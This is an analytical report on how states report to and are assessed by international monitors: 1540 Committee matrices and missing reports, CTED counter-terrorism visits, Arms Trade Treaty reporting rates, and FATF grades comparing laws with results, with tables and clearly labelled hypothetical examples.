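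The members seem to agree that their team does not fully replace the Panel. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, they urged the Council to restore the Panel with its former strength and structure. In late October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union again called for enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

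The Council has shown little sign of rebuilding the UN's own monitoring. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows that the Council's North Korea sanctions committee, which is supposed to receive states' reports, still had no chair for the year.

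## Reporting to the Security Council: missing reports and reporting fatigue

The committee that oversees resolution 1540 has no inspectors. It relies first on what each government reports, which its expert staff supplement with information from published laws. Nearly every government has sent at least one report, but many of those reports are now more than 15 years old.

### From a national report to a matrix

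The Security Council asked every state to report by 28 October 2004, six months after it adopted resolution 1540. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, a state should describe what it has done, or intends to do, to implement the resolution's three binding paragraphs and, where they apply, the less binding ones, such as those on control lists and assistance. The Committee sets no template, so a government can write a narrative, fill in the Committee's matrix or combine the two. A first report can therefore be quite short.

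The Committee's Group of Experts then records the measures in the matrix. Each row is a type of measure, such as a ban on acquiring weapons or a licence for exports. Most rows have separate cells for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and for laws and penalties. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) describes the most recent full revision at that time. The experts updated every matrix in 2014 and 2015, a working group of Committee members reviewed the results, and states received the drafts for comment before the Committee approved and published them. The experts had to rely increasingly on official information from open sources and from other international organisations.

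A state's matrix can include measures adopted years after its report, as Angola's does. The 1540 Committee dates Angola's report to 27 October 2004, one day before the deadline, but the matrix cites a nuclear law of 2007, a licensing decree of 2010 and a cooperation plan signed in September 2013. The experts must have found these in other sources.

| Measure | Entry for Angola | Basis |
|---|---|---|
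| Border control | Cross for all three weapon types | The customs code and tariff |
| Technical support for border control | Cross for all three | Red and green lanes for airport baggage; computerised customs clearance |
| Penalties for using nuclear or chemical weapons | Question mark | Criminal code provisions on nuclear energy and toxic gases |
| Control lists, transit, transshipment, brokering, end-user checks | Blank | None |

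Red and green baggage lanes add as much to a count of measures as a transit law would, even though the lanes have little to do with chemical weapons.

### What a blank cell can mean

A blank cell in the matrix may mean that the state has no measure, that it has no material to control, or that it has a measure nobody told the Committee about. The matrix's figures also depend on how the experts interpret each law.

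A lack of nuclear material clearly explains some blanks. In 2016 the 1540 Committee noted that one UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. Regions that used less nuclear energy had fewer measures for securing nuclear materials.

Other blanks in the matrices were due to missing information. Some of the measures that the experts added in the 2016 matrices came from laws passed before 2010 that had been in force all along, so the earlier blanks were wrong.

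States can also lose recorded measures when the experts interpret their laws more strictly. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with recorded laws to account for the production and use of biological materials fell from at least 62 to 52. The Committee attributed the drop in biological measures to a more rigorous interpretation of the laws, not to their repeal. The number of states with recorded controls on brokering nuclear goods fell from 74 to 65, and the Committee did not explain why.

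A cross, which marks a recorded measure, also needs careful interpretation. In 2016, 179 states had a recorded legal measure to account for the production of nuclear materials, mostly because they had safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many of these states had no nuclear material, and only 108 had penalties to enforce the measure.

Each matrix carries a notice that it is not a tool for measuring compliance, but the 2016 review called a matrix "a good indication of a State's record of implementation" and used the totals to measure progress. The totals are best read as a count of the laws that the experts found and accepted. They cannot show whether a blank is dangerous or whether officials use a law marked with a cross. They may also change from one review to the next for reasons unrelated to the state's behaviour.

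### Many reports, fewer measures

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members (96 per cent) had filed a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Committee's 2022 review, which had the same 185 reports, recorded 77 per cent of the possible measures for prohibiting weapons activities, 51 per cent for border and export controls, and 40 per cent for securing materials. The filing rate is therefore a poor measure of how much states have done.

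The 2016 review gives the fullest regional breakdown, with each figure a percentage of the possible measures.

| Region | Prohibitions | Securing materials | Border and export controls | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 27 | 18 | 28 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74 | 37 | 26 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 61 | 33 | 36 | 41 |
| Eastern Europe | 89 | 68 | 82 | 80 |
| Western Europe and others | 89 | 72 | 90 | 85 |
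| World | 66 | 42 | 43 | 48 |

Africa was 41 points behind Western Europe on prohibitions and 72 points behind on border and export controls. One would expect this if capacity matters, because export controls take far more staff than prohibitions do. Latin America and the Caribbean had nearly three-quarters of the possible prohibitions but only about a quarter of the trade controls. Differences in industry are a rival explanation, and a good one for the low figures on securing materials, but they explain less about border controls because goods can pass through a country that makes none of them.

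Between the two reviews, the world figure rose by 11 points for prohibitions and by eight for border and export controls, but fell by two for securing materials. In Africa, the figure rose by nine points for border and export controls and fell by three for securing materials. The comparison is rough because the Committee counted up to 332 measures for each state in 2016, while the later matrix has 228 fields.

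A percentage increase can make progress look larger than it is when the starting point is very low. The Institute for Security Studies' *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD* says that Africa's recorded measures rose by almost 61 per cent between 2010 and 2015. The Committee put Africa's gain since 2011 at ten percentage points, which brought it to 28 per cent. Both figures refer to much the same change.

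### The eight states that have never reported

After an early rush, first reports came in slowly. In a Stanford University study, *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540*, Weiner, Braun and colleagues (2007) counted 129 by May 2006 and only seven more by August 2007. The total reached 176 in April 2016. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2022) records that the 185th came from Mozambique, about 17 years late. No state has filed a first report since.

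Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* (2024) identifies the eight non-reporting states as North Korea, Somalia, Chad, Mali, Guinea, Mauritania, The Gambia and Eswatini. All but North Korea are in Africa. The total has not changed since then, so the list is presumably the same.

Secrecy is a plausible reason for North Korea's failure to report, since it has little to gain by describing its controls to the Council. Conflict may well be the reason for Somalia's. Horn Observer describes a Somali government largely confined to the capital, militias looting arms, and officials implicated in arms sales. Somali ministries declined to comment. But conflict does not always stop governments from reporting. Afghanistan, Libya, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen have all had recent civil wars, and none is on the list.

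A shortage of diplomats does not explain the list either. No Pacific or Caribbean island state is on it, although several have far smaller foreign ministries than Guinea or Mauritania. Fatigue is also an odd explanation when a state has never sent a report, unless reporting to other bodies had already worn out its officials.

Low priority is the most likely reason Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea and Mauritania have not reported, though this conclusion rests only on eliminating other explanations. They lose nothing by not reporting, and the report is not mandatory, contrary to Horn Observer's headline. In June 2024 and again in September 2025, the Committee wrote to the states that had not reported, without result.

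The Gambia may soon provide better evidence. UNODA planned a workshop in Banjul for July 2026 to help Gambian ministries organise the work. If a report follows within a year or so, the government probably lacked help or a responsible official. If none follows, a lack of interest is the more likely cause.

### Reports after the first

Weiner and colleagues warned of "reporting fatigue" in 2007, when the resolution was only three years old. By then the Committee had sent states a follow-up questionnaire, and 87 had answered it.

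Later filings fit the warning. The 1540 Committee had received 430 reports by April 2016. Of these, 331 arrived between 2004 and 2008, or nearly 80 a year, and 80 arrived in the five years to April 2016, or 16 a year. The Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) gives a total of 539, or about 12 more a year since April 2016. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025.

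Many governments stopped after one report. In 2016, 63 of the 176 reporting states had filed only once, and in 2022 the figure was 61 of 185. Liberia has filed more than once, but its last report dates from 2013.

Fatigue explains only part of the decline. The Committee asked for less after the early years, since the Council encourages additional reports only "when appropriate" or at the Committee's request. A state whose laws have not changed has nothing new to report. Governments may also have noticed how little use anyone made of their answers. Weiner and colleagues found that the Committee had not updated its public database of national laws in the 15 months after its launch.

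### What a small ministry owes in a year

The 1540 report is one of many, and the same few officials usually also handle the counter-terrorism duties in resolution 1373, UN sanctions and the arms treaties. Some of this work follows a yearly timetable, but some arrives without warning when the Council adopts a new resolution. In March 2016, for example, the North Korea sanctions committee discussed states' obligation to report and their requests for guidance (UN Security Council, 2016).

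This example uses an invented foreign ministry of 40 people, two of whom cover all UN and disarmament business. The country belongs to the main arms treaties. The working days below are guesses and exclude the time that customs, police and health officials spend supplying the answers.

| What the ministry sends | When | Assumed days |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty report on imports and exports | Yearly, by 31 May | 10 |
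| Entry for the UN's register of conventional arms | Yearly, from the same figures | 2 |
| Chemical weapons declarations and an update on legislation | Yearly | 8 |
| Information exchange under the biological weapons treaty | Yearly | 10 |
| Landmine and cluster munition reports | Yearly | 6 |
| Corrections to the 1540 matrix | By the end of May in 2026 | 12 |
| Answers to the Counter-Terrorism Committee under resolution 1373 | On request | 15 |
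| Reports and replies on sanctions | On request, or after a new resolution | 9 |
| Total | | 72 |

The two officials have 220 working days each a year, or 440 in total. If speeches, votes, visits and conferences take three-quarters of that time, 110 days remain, and reporting takes 72 of them. The load is heavy but possible. Even if every reporting task took 50% longer than assumed, the total would be 108 days, just within the 110 available.

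The margin disappears easily. If one official moves to an embassy and nobody replaces her, the remaining official has 55 days for 72 days of work. Deadlines also bunch together in April and May, when the two officials have about 18 days for reporting but the Arms Trade Treaty report and the 1540 corrections alone need 22. A ministry like this would often file late and would skip reports that nobody reminds it to file.

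Workload can explain why a state has not updated its 1540 report, but hardly why it has sent nothing for more than 20 years. A first report would have taken 20 days, less than 1 per cent of the time that these two officials have had for reporting since 2004.

### A comparison with the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, is a useful comparison because its members owe both a one-off report and a yearly one. Members also chose to join, so resentment of the Security Council cannot explain missing reports.

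The one-off report describes a state's controls, much like a first 1540 report. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation from the treaty's secretariat, counts 94 of these reports out of the 116 due, or 81 per cent, although the slide gives the rate as 85 per cent. The rate for the yearly report on arms imports and exports was only 61 per cent for 2025.

States have had a decade to send their late reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025, so the steep fall in the yearly rate from 87 per cent for 2015 may overstate the decline. A fairer comparison uses the rate at the first members' conference after each year.

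| Year covered | Filed by the next conference (%) | Filed by August 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72 | 87 |
| 2016 | 63 | 79 |
| 2017 | 54 | 75 |
| 2020 | 54 | 75 |
| 2022 | 58 | 73 |
| 2024 | 64 | 69 |
| 2025 | 61 | 61 |

On this measure, reporting fell sharply over the first two years and has stayed between 54 and 64 per cent since. If fatigue had kept building up, the rate should have kept falling. Fatigue may explain the early drop, but so may the change in membership. The number of states that owed a yearly report rose from 61 for 2015 to 115 for 2025, and the founding members may have been keener to report than those that joined later.

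The effect of secrecy on reporting is easier to test here because states can file reports without making them public. States kept 8 per cent of yearly reports private for 2015, 35 per cent for 2020 and 30 per cent for 2025. About four in ten governments still filed nothing for 2025, even though they could have reported privately. Secrecy therefore seems to affect how states report more than whether they do, unless some governments don't trust the secretariat to keep their figures private.

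Late reports are the best sign that at least some of the states that had not reported were short of staff rather than indifferent. Between March and August 2026, the secretariat received 11 overdue reports, the oldest for 2017. Five came from Seychelles, four from the Bahamas and two from Samoa. An indifferent government would be unlikely to report its arms imports from years before. Nijs doesn't say what prompted the reports, so the cause could have been outside help, a new official or pressure from other members.

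### Ways to lighten the load

Pre-filled matrices save the most work. The experts prepare a draft for all 193 states, including those that have never reported, and the ministry only has to correct it. But the drafts rely on open sources, so they will be weakest for states that do not publish their laws online, often the poorest ones, and errors remain if the ministry does not respond. Writing a report also makes customs, health and police officials compare what they do, and a government loses that benefit if it leaves the matrix to the experts.

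Even a rich state like the United Kingdom has work to do on its matrix. A British diplomat told UNODA that the country would use the 2027 review for a "full refresh" of the matrix, involving several departments.

Some evidence supports **combined reports**. Arms Trade Treaty members can have their yearly report passed on to UNODA for the UN's arms register. Nijs found that members did this with 39 per cent of their reports for 2021 and 59 per cent of those for 2025. This spares officials a second form, but the overall filing rate did not rise much over the same years. Easier filing does not always attract users. Thirteen states used the treaty's online tool to report for 2018, and only six did for 2025.

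A combined report would work less well for resolution 1540 because the resolution's duties go beyond those in the treaties. The 1540 Committee found that even states with laws implementing all the relevant treaties often did not cover everything in paragraph 2. For instance, counter-terrorism treaties generally require proof of terrorist intent, but the resolution does not. Only 41 states had a law on delivery systems for nuclear weapons in 2016, partly because no treaty required one. The Committee could copy treaty reports into much of the matrix, but it would still have to ask states about the rest.

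Regional coordinators can raise reporting when officials are already at a meeting. At a workshop on biological weapons in Liberia in April 2026, UNODA's coordinator for Africa discussed updating the country's 1540 contacts and its 2013 report, and provided templates. This takes almost no extra ministry time. It is harder to establish whether it produces reports. The Committee noted that Africa's gains by 2016 coincided with closer work with the African Union. But states with few recorded measures in 2011 gained about 12 points on average regardless of region, compared with four for states with many, so some of Africa's rise would probably have happened anyway.

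Visits and direct contact have the best record with states that have not reported. The number of non-reporters fell from 25 in 2011 to 17 in 2016 and eight in 2022, during years when the 1540 Committee gave them particular attention. The *Review of the implementation of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015* credits the Committee's "special efforts" with three first reports. The chair met several non-reporters in 2024, but none has filed since, so the remaining eight may be harder cases. States still seek this kind of help, and by August 2025, 11 had asked the Committee for direct assistance with a report or an action plan.

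Weiner and colleagues suggested tailoring the questions to the risks each state poses. A country with a busy port would answer questions about transit, while one with no nuclear material would skip questions about securing it. This would reduce the work without losing much information. But they also proposed an extensive set of new questions about how states enforce their laws. The answers would be more valuable than another list of statutes, though they would take a small ministry much more work. The Committee could limit these questions to states with significant industry or trade.

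### The monitors' own shortages and the 2027 review

The Group of Experts that reads the reports is also short of staff. It should have nine members, but Security Council Report found that it had six in March 2026. With six, each expert would cover about 32 countries instead of about 21, which amounts to more than 7,000 fields per expert at 228 fields a country.

The Committee also had no chair at that point, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees. The United States gave the annual briefing in the chair's place. In 2025 the Committee had revised its programme of work six times without reaching agreement. Britain, as vice-chair, got the 2026 programme adopted on a single draft by leaving out subjects likely to cause a dispute. According to UNODA, cuts to UN staff had also made translation slower. UNODA's June newsletter listed Montenegro's official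 as Argentina's contact.

The shortage is partly political. The experts need every Committee member's consent before they act on a proposal. The United States wants looser control over them, while Russia insists on strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings, which are among the cheaper ways to reach small states. The American delegate made a similar complaint when the Council renewed the Committee's mandate in 2022, saying that an unnamed member had blocked changes to make it more effective (WorldECR, 2022).

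The Council wants the Committee's next comprehensive review before December 2027, according to the United Nations (2022). In December 2025, the Committee agreed on how to conduct the review. It began updating the matrices and invited states to send corrections by the end of May 2026. It also moved its open briefing for member states from March to October, when disarmament diplomats are already in New York for the General Assembly.

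Recording why a cell is blank would be useful. The Committee already accepted in 2016 that considering a state's industry and its place in the supply chain might help. The experts would need some time to add separate codes for "no such material" and "no information", but a ministry could check them quickly.

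## Visits and surveys by UN counter-terrorism experts

The 1540 Committee works mainly from documents. CTED, the expert staff that monitors resolution 1373, also visits countries to question the officials who implement the resolution. These visits give CTED better evidence of what states can do, but it publishes little of that evidence in a form that outsiders can check.

### How CTED assesses a state

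CTED starts with a desk review. Its staff keep a detailed survey of each of the 193 UN members, drawing on governments' reports and updates, earlier visits, workshops and other international organisations. If a government agrees to a visit, CTED's experts go on behalf of the Counter-Terrorism Committee, often with specialists from bodies such as INTERPOL and the World Customs Organization. They look for progress, good practices, shortfalls and the areas where the state most needs help, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025).

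The visit leads to a report with recommendations, which the Committee adopts. CTED then tries to link the state's needs to existing assistance projects.

Follow-up is the weakest step. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who once worked for CTED, writes in Global Observatory's *CTED’s Mandate Renewal* that it is unclear how far states act on the reports. Some governments, including those of the Philippines, South Africa and the Maldives, have voluntarily told the Committee how they responded, but they could choose which recommendations to mention.

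### What a visit adds, and who sees the result

A government can truthfully report that it has a financial intelligence unit, but it takes closer questioning to learn whether the unit can do anything with the reports that banks send it. CTED's *Thematic summary assessment of gaps* (2021) describes one unit that had no direct access to its own citizens' financial information and no mandate to ask banks for more. Several others lacked software to analyse what they received. Two years later, CTED found that some units still processed their data by hand and some had no access to customs records of suspicious cash declarations.

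The pandemic showed how much CTED's own staff value visiting in person. In 2021 they held the first part of 13 visits online, but left the operational details of measures against terrorist financing, and in most cases the subject of cash couriers, for the later trips.

The reports on individual states are confidential unless the government decides otherwise, which may well make officials more candid. In 2022, several states told CTED that they lacked the skills to detect and investigate terrorist financing, which few governments would admit in public.

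But secrecy also keeps the findings from people who could act on them. Chowdhury Fink reports that CTED sometimes finishes a report long after the visit, if at all, and that many UN agencies gained access only in the last few years. Private companies still have almost no access, although banks hold much of the relevant information. Finland has published its report, and several other states release theirs on request. When a state does not release its report, a donor deciding whether to pay for border equipment there may have to repeat the UN's work, and a researcher cannot check whether the state fixed the problems the experts found.

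### The 2021 global survey

CTED publishes overviews by region and subject. Its *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021) updates one from 2016. It reports gains in practical capacity as well as in legislation. Many states had set up specialised police units, trained officers for them, and built watch lists and databases. Some had given more of their agencies access to INTERPOL's communications system. But states often did not apply their new terrorist financing laws consistently or fully, and many still needed training and equipment. Most states CTED visited also had trouble using intelligence in court and getting legal help from abroad.

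North African states had partly closed a gap in counter-terrorism strategy since 2016. Five of the six states in CTED's grouping now had some form of strategy. Two had written theirs down and put an agency in charge, while three coordinated the work without a formal document. Those three had no detailed action plan and rarely dealt with how to prosecute or reintegrate fighters returning from Iraq and Syria. Law enforcement agencies in four states assessed the terrorist threat at least to some extent, but two states did not seem to do so systematically.

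CTED's worry about the neighbouring Sahel was more basic. Terrorist groups had put down roots in states with weak institutions, including weak border controls.

Prosecutors in some European Union countries have charged returning fighters with war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide as well as terrorism, which can bring longer sentences. These charges require evidence from a foreign war zone that will stand up in court, and CTED calls gathering it an enormous challenge for states generally. A justice ministry with a handful of prosecutors has little chance of doing so alone.

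The Pacific islands complicate any simple ranking of states by resources. CTED rated their risk as low and noted that none of them had ever suffered a terrorist attack, so a missing database there may not indicate much danger. CTED also warns readers not to think badly of states it does not mention, so its examples of progress are not a ranking.

### Terrorist financing: laws ahead of cases

In resolution 2462 of 2019, the Council asked CTED for a yearly assessment of the gaps in states' measures against terrorist financing. These assessments are the closest thing to a running record of whether states use the laws they have passed.

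| Assessment | Main evidence | Laws | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Online part of 13 visits, 12 of them with sessions on financing | Some offences did not cover paying for a foreign fighter's travel, or covered only financial assets | Many states with the required law chose not to bring financing charges |
| 2022 | Eight of those visits completed in person, and three others | Remaining gaps mostly technical | More than half of the visited states had frozen no funds in recent years |
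| 2023 | Eight visits, and FATF reports published that year | Some authorities read the offence too narrowly | Judges often dismissed cases for lack of conclusive evidence |
| 2024–2025 | 29 African states | Some progress towards global standards | Few investigations; police and financial intelligence units short of capacity |

CTED's *Thematic summary assessment of gaps* (2022) found that the remaining faults in the offence itself needed only limited amendments or clearer court practice, but that investigation and prosecution were still difficult "on many levels". The 2023 *Thematic summary assessment of gaps* warns that without effective investigation and prosecution, even a perfectly compliant law is a "dead letter". A 2018 FATF review had already found that only 29 per cent of the assessed jurisdictions had prosecuted anyone for the offence.

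The latest round of CTED's *Thematic summary assessment of gaps* focuses on Africa, where couriers and informal money transfers carry much of the terrorist funding and governments regulate mobile money poorly. CTED reports that most of the 29 governments rarely detected cash crossing their borders because they had no system for analysing or sharing data on it. Amending the criminal code would not improve detection.

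A state may prosecute few terrorist financing cases for reasons other than a lack of resources. CTED accepts that prosecutors may reasonably ignore a single payment to a relative for basic needs, or prefer another charge that is easier to prove. It therefore compares a state's cases with its level of risk. But that risk level often comes from the government's own assessment. CTED found many of these assessments outdated or incomplete, so a state that has never looked for terrorist financing can appear to have little of it to prosecute.

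Some of the 2022 findings avoid this problem. Several countries knew of foreign fighters, and their courts had even convicted some, but they had opened no financial investigation to find out who had paid.

The 2023 figures also suggest that money and training would solve only part of the problem. CTED found that 88 per cent of states had gaps in running financial investigations alongside terrorism cases, and 69 per cent had gaps in expertise and resources. If both figures cover the same states, at least 19 per cent had adequate expertise and resources but still had gaps in their financial investigations. These states may have lacked a legal basis or standard procedure for such investigations, or any interest in conducting them. A gap this widespread is also unlikely to be confined to poor states.

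### How far to trust the findings

CTED does not say how many states those percentages cover. They cannot come from its eight visits in 2023 alone, because five of eight states would be 63 per cent and six would be 75. A group of 26 states would fit all the published figures. The rest of the evidence presumably came from that year's FATF reports. CTED's findings on terrorist financing are therefore partly FATF's, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it appears.

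The yearly assessments do not follow a fixed group of states either. Eight of the 2022 visits completed visits begun in 2021, and the latest round covers only Africa. The claim that laws were catching up rests on the experts' assessments of different countries at different stages of a visit. It is plausible, because passing an amendment is easier than building a specialised police unit, but CTED has not measured it as a trend.

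The global survey has a similar weakness. CTED states that it rests on its experts' "professional judgment", and it publishes no scores. Most findings refer to "many", "several" or "some" states, and readers outside CTED cannot tell whether "many" meant the same thing in 2016 and 2021. Even so, an expert who has seen 20 financial intelligence units may judge the next one better than any checklist could.

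CTED made 181 visits to 117 states between 2005 and 2021, so 76 UN members had never received one. For those 76, CTED had to rely on what governments and other organisations told it. Some of the 117 states may have had their only visit more than ten years before the survey.

### A list that keeps growing

The Council has adopted more than 40 resolutions on counter-terrorism since resolution 1373. Some add binding duties and others only give guidance. They cover incitement, aviation security, foreign fighters, organised crime and many other subjects. Resolution 1373 covered border controls and identity papers. Resolution 2396 of 2017 added systems to receive passenger data before a flight arrives, the capacity to analyse airline booking records, and watch lists of known and suspected terrorists. Even a state with one small airport needs computer systems and permanent staff to meet these requirements.

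A hypothetical example illustrates the critics' point. Suppose a state carried out 30 of 50 required measures in 2010. By 2021 it carried out 45, but the list had grown to 90.

| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures required | 50 | 90 |
| Measures carried out | 30 | 45 |
| Share carried out | 60% | 50% |
| Measures missing | 20 | 45 |

The state did 50% more, but its number of gaps more than doubled. A reader who saw only the number of gaps might conclude that 11 years of assistance had failed. The consultations that Chowdhury Fink ran with Rosand and Millar produced a related complaint that the Council asked too much of states that wanted to manage the threat but lacked the capacity, and gave them too little support.

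CTED's defenders can fairly attribute the longer visit reports largely to the Council, which, as Chowdhury Fink points out in her Global Observatory article, gave CTED more resolutions to cover. She also argues that visits get ministries talking to one another and help states with less capacity catch up. Her experience inside CTED makes her well informed but hardly neutral.

The stronger defence of the longer list is that the threat changed. When people began travelling to join the Islamic State group, some governments had no law against joining a foreign terrorist group, and the laws they then passed could not cover earlier conduct. A state that had done everything on the 2001 list could still have been unable to prosecute a returning fighter, and the longer list exposed that real gap.

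This defence works for states that such fighters leave, cross or return to, but it is much weaker for a Pacific island that has never had an attack. CTED could answer much of the criticism by reporting progress on the older duties separately from the newer ones. In the invented example, if 42 of the 45 measures carried out in 2021 came from the original 50, the state's compliance with its 2010 duties would have risen from 60 to 84 per cent.

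### The 2025 renewal

On 29 December 2025 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2810, which extends CTED's mandate to 5 January 2029 without changing its tasks. The end date was a compromise on the only major point of dispute. According to Security Council Report, the United States, which drafted the text, wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other 14 members wanted the usual four years.

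The Council passed up a chance to reconsider what CTED is for. When it last renewed the mandate, in 2021, it asked CTED to review the effectiveness, timeliness and impact of its visits and recommendations. Nearly four years later, that review was still not available to the public or to most UN members. Chowdhury Fink described CTED as under strain, with budget cuts, tensions between governments and little interest among states in using the Committee. The United States was pressing for deeper cuts to the UN budget at the time.

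Visits have become less frequent. CTED averaged nearly 11 a year between 2005 and 2021, but made eight in 2023 and seven in 2025. Its executive director, Natalia Gherman, told a briefing that the latest seven were to Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia (UN, *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026). Visiting four European states is consistent with a duty that applies to everyone, but it left three visits for states where lack of means is likely to be the main problem. At seven visits a year, CTED would need more than 27 years to visit every UN member once.

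## Rating results as well as laws: FATF evaluations of poorer states

CTED keeps most of its findings on individual states confidential, but FATF publishes a full set of grades for every country it evaluates, so anyone can compare a state's laws with its results. Poor states often score far higher on their laws than on their results, as do many rich states.

### Forty grades for laws, 11 for results

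A FATF mutual evaluation gives each country 51 grades. Forty are for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws, rules and powers that each Recommendation requires. The other 11 are for effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves each of FATF's "Immediate Outcomes". Both scales have four grades, which FATF (2026) defines in its ratings tables.

| Grade for a Recommendation | Meaning | Grade for an Outcome | Meaning |
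|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Achieved barely or not at all; fundamental improvements needed |

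Under the first eight of the 11 Outcomes, a country has to understand its risks, help foreign investigators, supervise banks and other businesses, and know who really owns its companies. It also has to use financial intelligence, prosecute money launderers and confiscate criminal property. The last three Outcomes cover prosecuting people who finance terrorism and stopping terrorists and weapons programmes from moving money.

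A simple way to compare countries is to count the grades in the top half of each scale. The technical share is the proportion of the 40 Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant, and the results share is the proportion of the 11 Outcomes rated high or substantial. The figures below are for five jurisdictions in FATF's table, as updated on 16 January 2025 (FATF 2025).

| Jurisdiction | Income group | Recommendations | Outcomes |
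|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | Low | 14 (35%) | 0 |
| Malawi | Low | 34 (85%) | 0 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Lower-middle | 40 (100%) | 0 |
| France | High | 37 (93%) | 9 (82%) |
| Cayman Islands | High | 40 (100%) | 0 |

The link between wealth and FATF ratings depends on which countries are compared. Results appear to improve with wealth if one compares only Chad, Kyrgyzstan and France. But the Cayman Islands, a rich financial centre, has no more good results than Chad, and Malawi's laws score nearly as well as France's.

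### Grades by income group

The medians are more reliable than a few examples. The next table covers the 148 jurisdictions from Albania to Serbia in FATF's alphabetical list, grouped by the World Bank's mid-2025 income groups. The Cook Islands and the Holy See are not in any income group.

| Income group | Jurisdictions | Median Recommendations | Median Outcomes | With no Outcome rated high or substantial |
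|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 19 (48%) | 0 | 14 (100%) |
| Lower-middle | 34 | 30 (75%) | 0 | 23 (68%) |
| Upper-middle | 38 | 32.5 (81%) | 2 (18%) | 10 (26%) |
| High | 60 | 37 (93%) | 3.5 (32%) | 9 (15%) |

Laws and results both improve with income, but laws improve at a lower income level. Most of the improvement in laws comes between the low-income and lower-middle-income groups, where the median rises by 11 Recommendations. The median for results does not rise until the upper-middle-income group. Lower-middle-income states therefore have the widest gap between laws and results, and the poorest states have a smaller gap only because their laws are weak too.

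The states with zero good results also differ from one another. The 14 low-income states received 154 Outcome grades, of which 137 were low and 17 moderate. Malawi alone earned seven of the moderate grades. Its system works noticeably better than Chad's, which got 11 lows, though both have zero good results.

### How old the grades are

Some of the gap between laws and results comes from how FATF updates its table. After an evaluation, a country can ask for new grades on its laws as it amends them, but FATF almost never changes the Outcome grades until the next full evaluation. Norway, which had three Outcome grades raised in 2019, is an exception.

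Ratings of laws and results are hard to compare when they date from different times, as Mauritania's do. When assessors reported on it in May 2018, it had satisfactory laws for five of the 40 Recommendations and low grades on all 11 Outcomes. By November 2021 it had satisfactory laws for 35 Recommendations, but its Outcome grades dated from before nearly all of those laws. Pakistan went from 10 Recommendations to 38 in under three years, and its Outcome grades also stayed as they were in 2019. Neither case shows that the new laws failed, because nobody had graded what happened after they passed.

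Using only the grades from each state's original evaluation makes little difference for low-income states, lowering their median from 19 Recommendations to 18.5. Most of them had passed too few laws since their evaluations to affect the result much.

This way of updating also gives governments an odd incentive. A finance ministry that passes an amendment can see its grade rise within a year or so, while one that trains better investigators may wait most of a decade for credit. Copying a statute from a template is therefore sensible, even for a government that also wants results.

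### Belgium and the gap in rich states

Rich states can also have good laws and weak results, as Belgium shows. In December 2025, FATF rated it compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the 40 Recommendations, but substantial on only two of the 11 Outcomes and moderate on the other nine. According to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), from the news service MoneyLaundering.com, the 309-page report followed a three-week assessment. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that Belgium needed further action "to put policies into practice".

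FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) describes reforms to Belgian legislation since the previous evaluation in 2015. Yet both of Belgium's totals were lower than in the old table, where it had 37 Recommendations and four Outcomes. The lower law total may not mean that the laws got worse, because FATF had updated its standards in the meantime. Belgium's one non-compliant grade was for the Recommendation on new technologies.

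A gap between laws and results is therefore normal. Poverty seems to add two problems, since the poorest states often lack the laws as well and their results tend to be low rather than moderate. Belgium had no low grades. About one in seven Outcome grades was low among the 60 high-income jurisdictions, compared with nearly nine in ten among the low-income states.

Small size may also contribute to low grades. Iceland, which is rich but has fewer than half a million people, had six low grades. Barbados had seven, and Saint Kitts and Nevis had eight. A very small administration may not have enough investigators for complex financial cases, however much it pays them. But the Holy See, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which are also small, had no low grades.

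### FATF's global findings of 2022

FATF reached a similar conclusion worldwide in a report on its fourth round of evaluations (FATF 2022). By then it had graded 120 of 205 jurisdictions. It found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily written the Recommendations into laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

The results were much worse. About 97 per cent of the assessed countries received low or moderate grades for how well their banks and other businesses guard against dirty money, and only 10 per cent supervised those businesses effectively. Laws and results can be compared most directly on company ownership. Fifty-two per cent of jurisdictions had adequate laws to reveal who owns a company, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective at revealing it.

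FATF blamed some of this on a "tick box" approach, in which countries adopt laws without focusing on results. It also said that results are often poor because governments have not yet had time to act on their new policies. If time is the problem, results should improve as the laws age, but they won't if governments are just ticking boxes.

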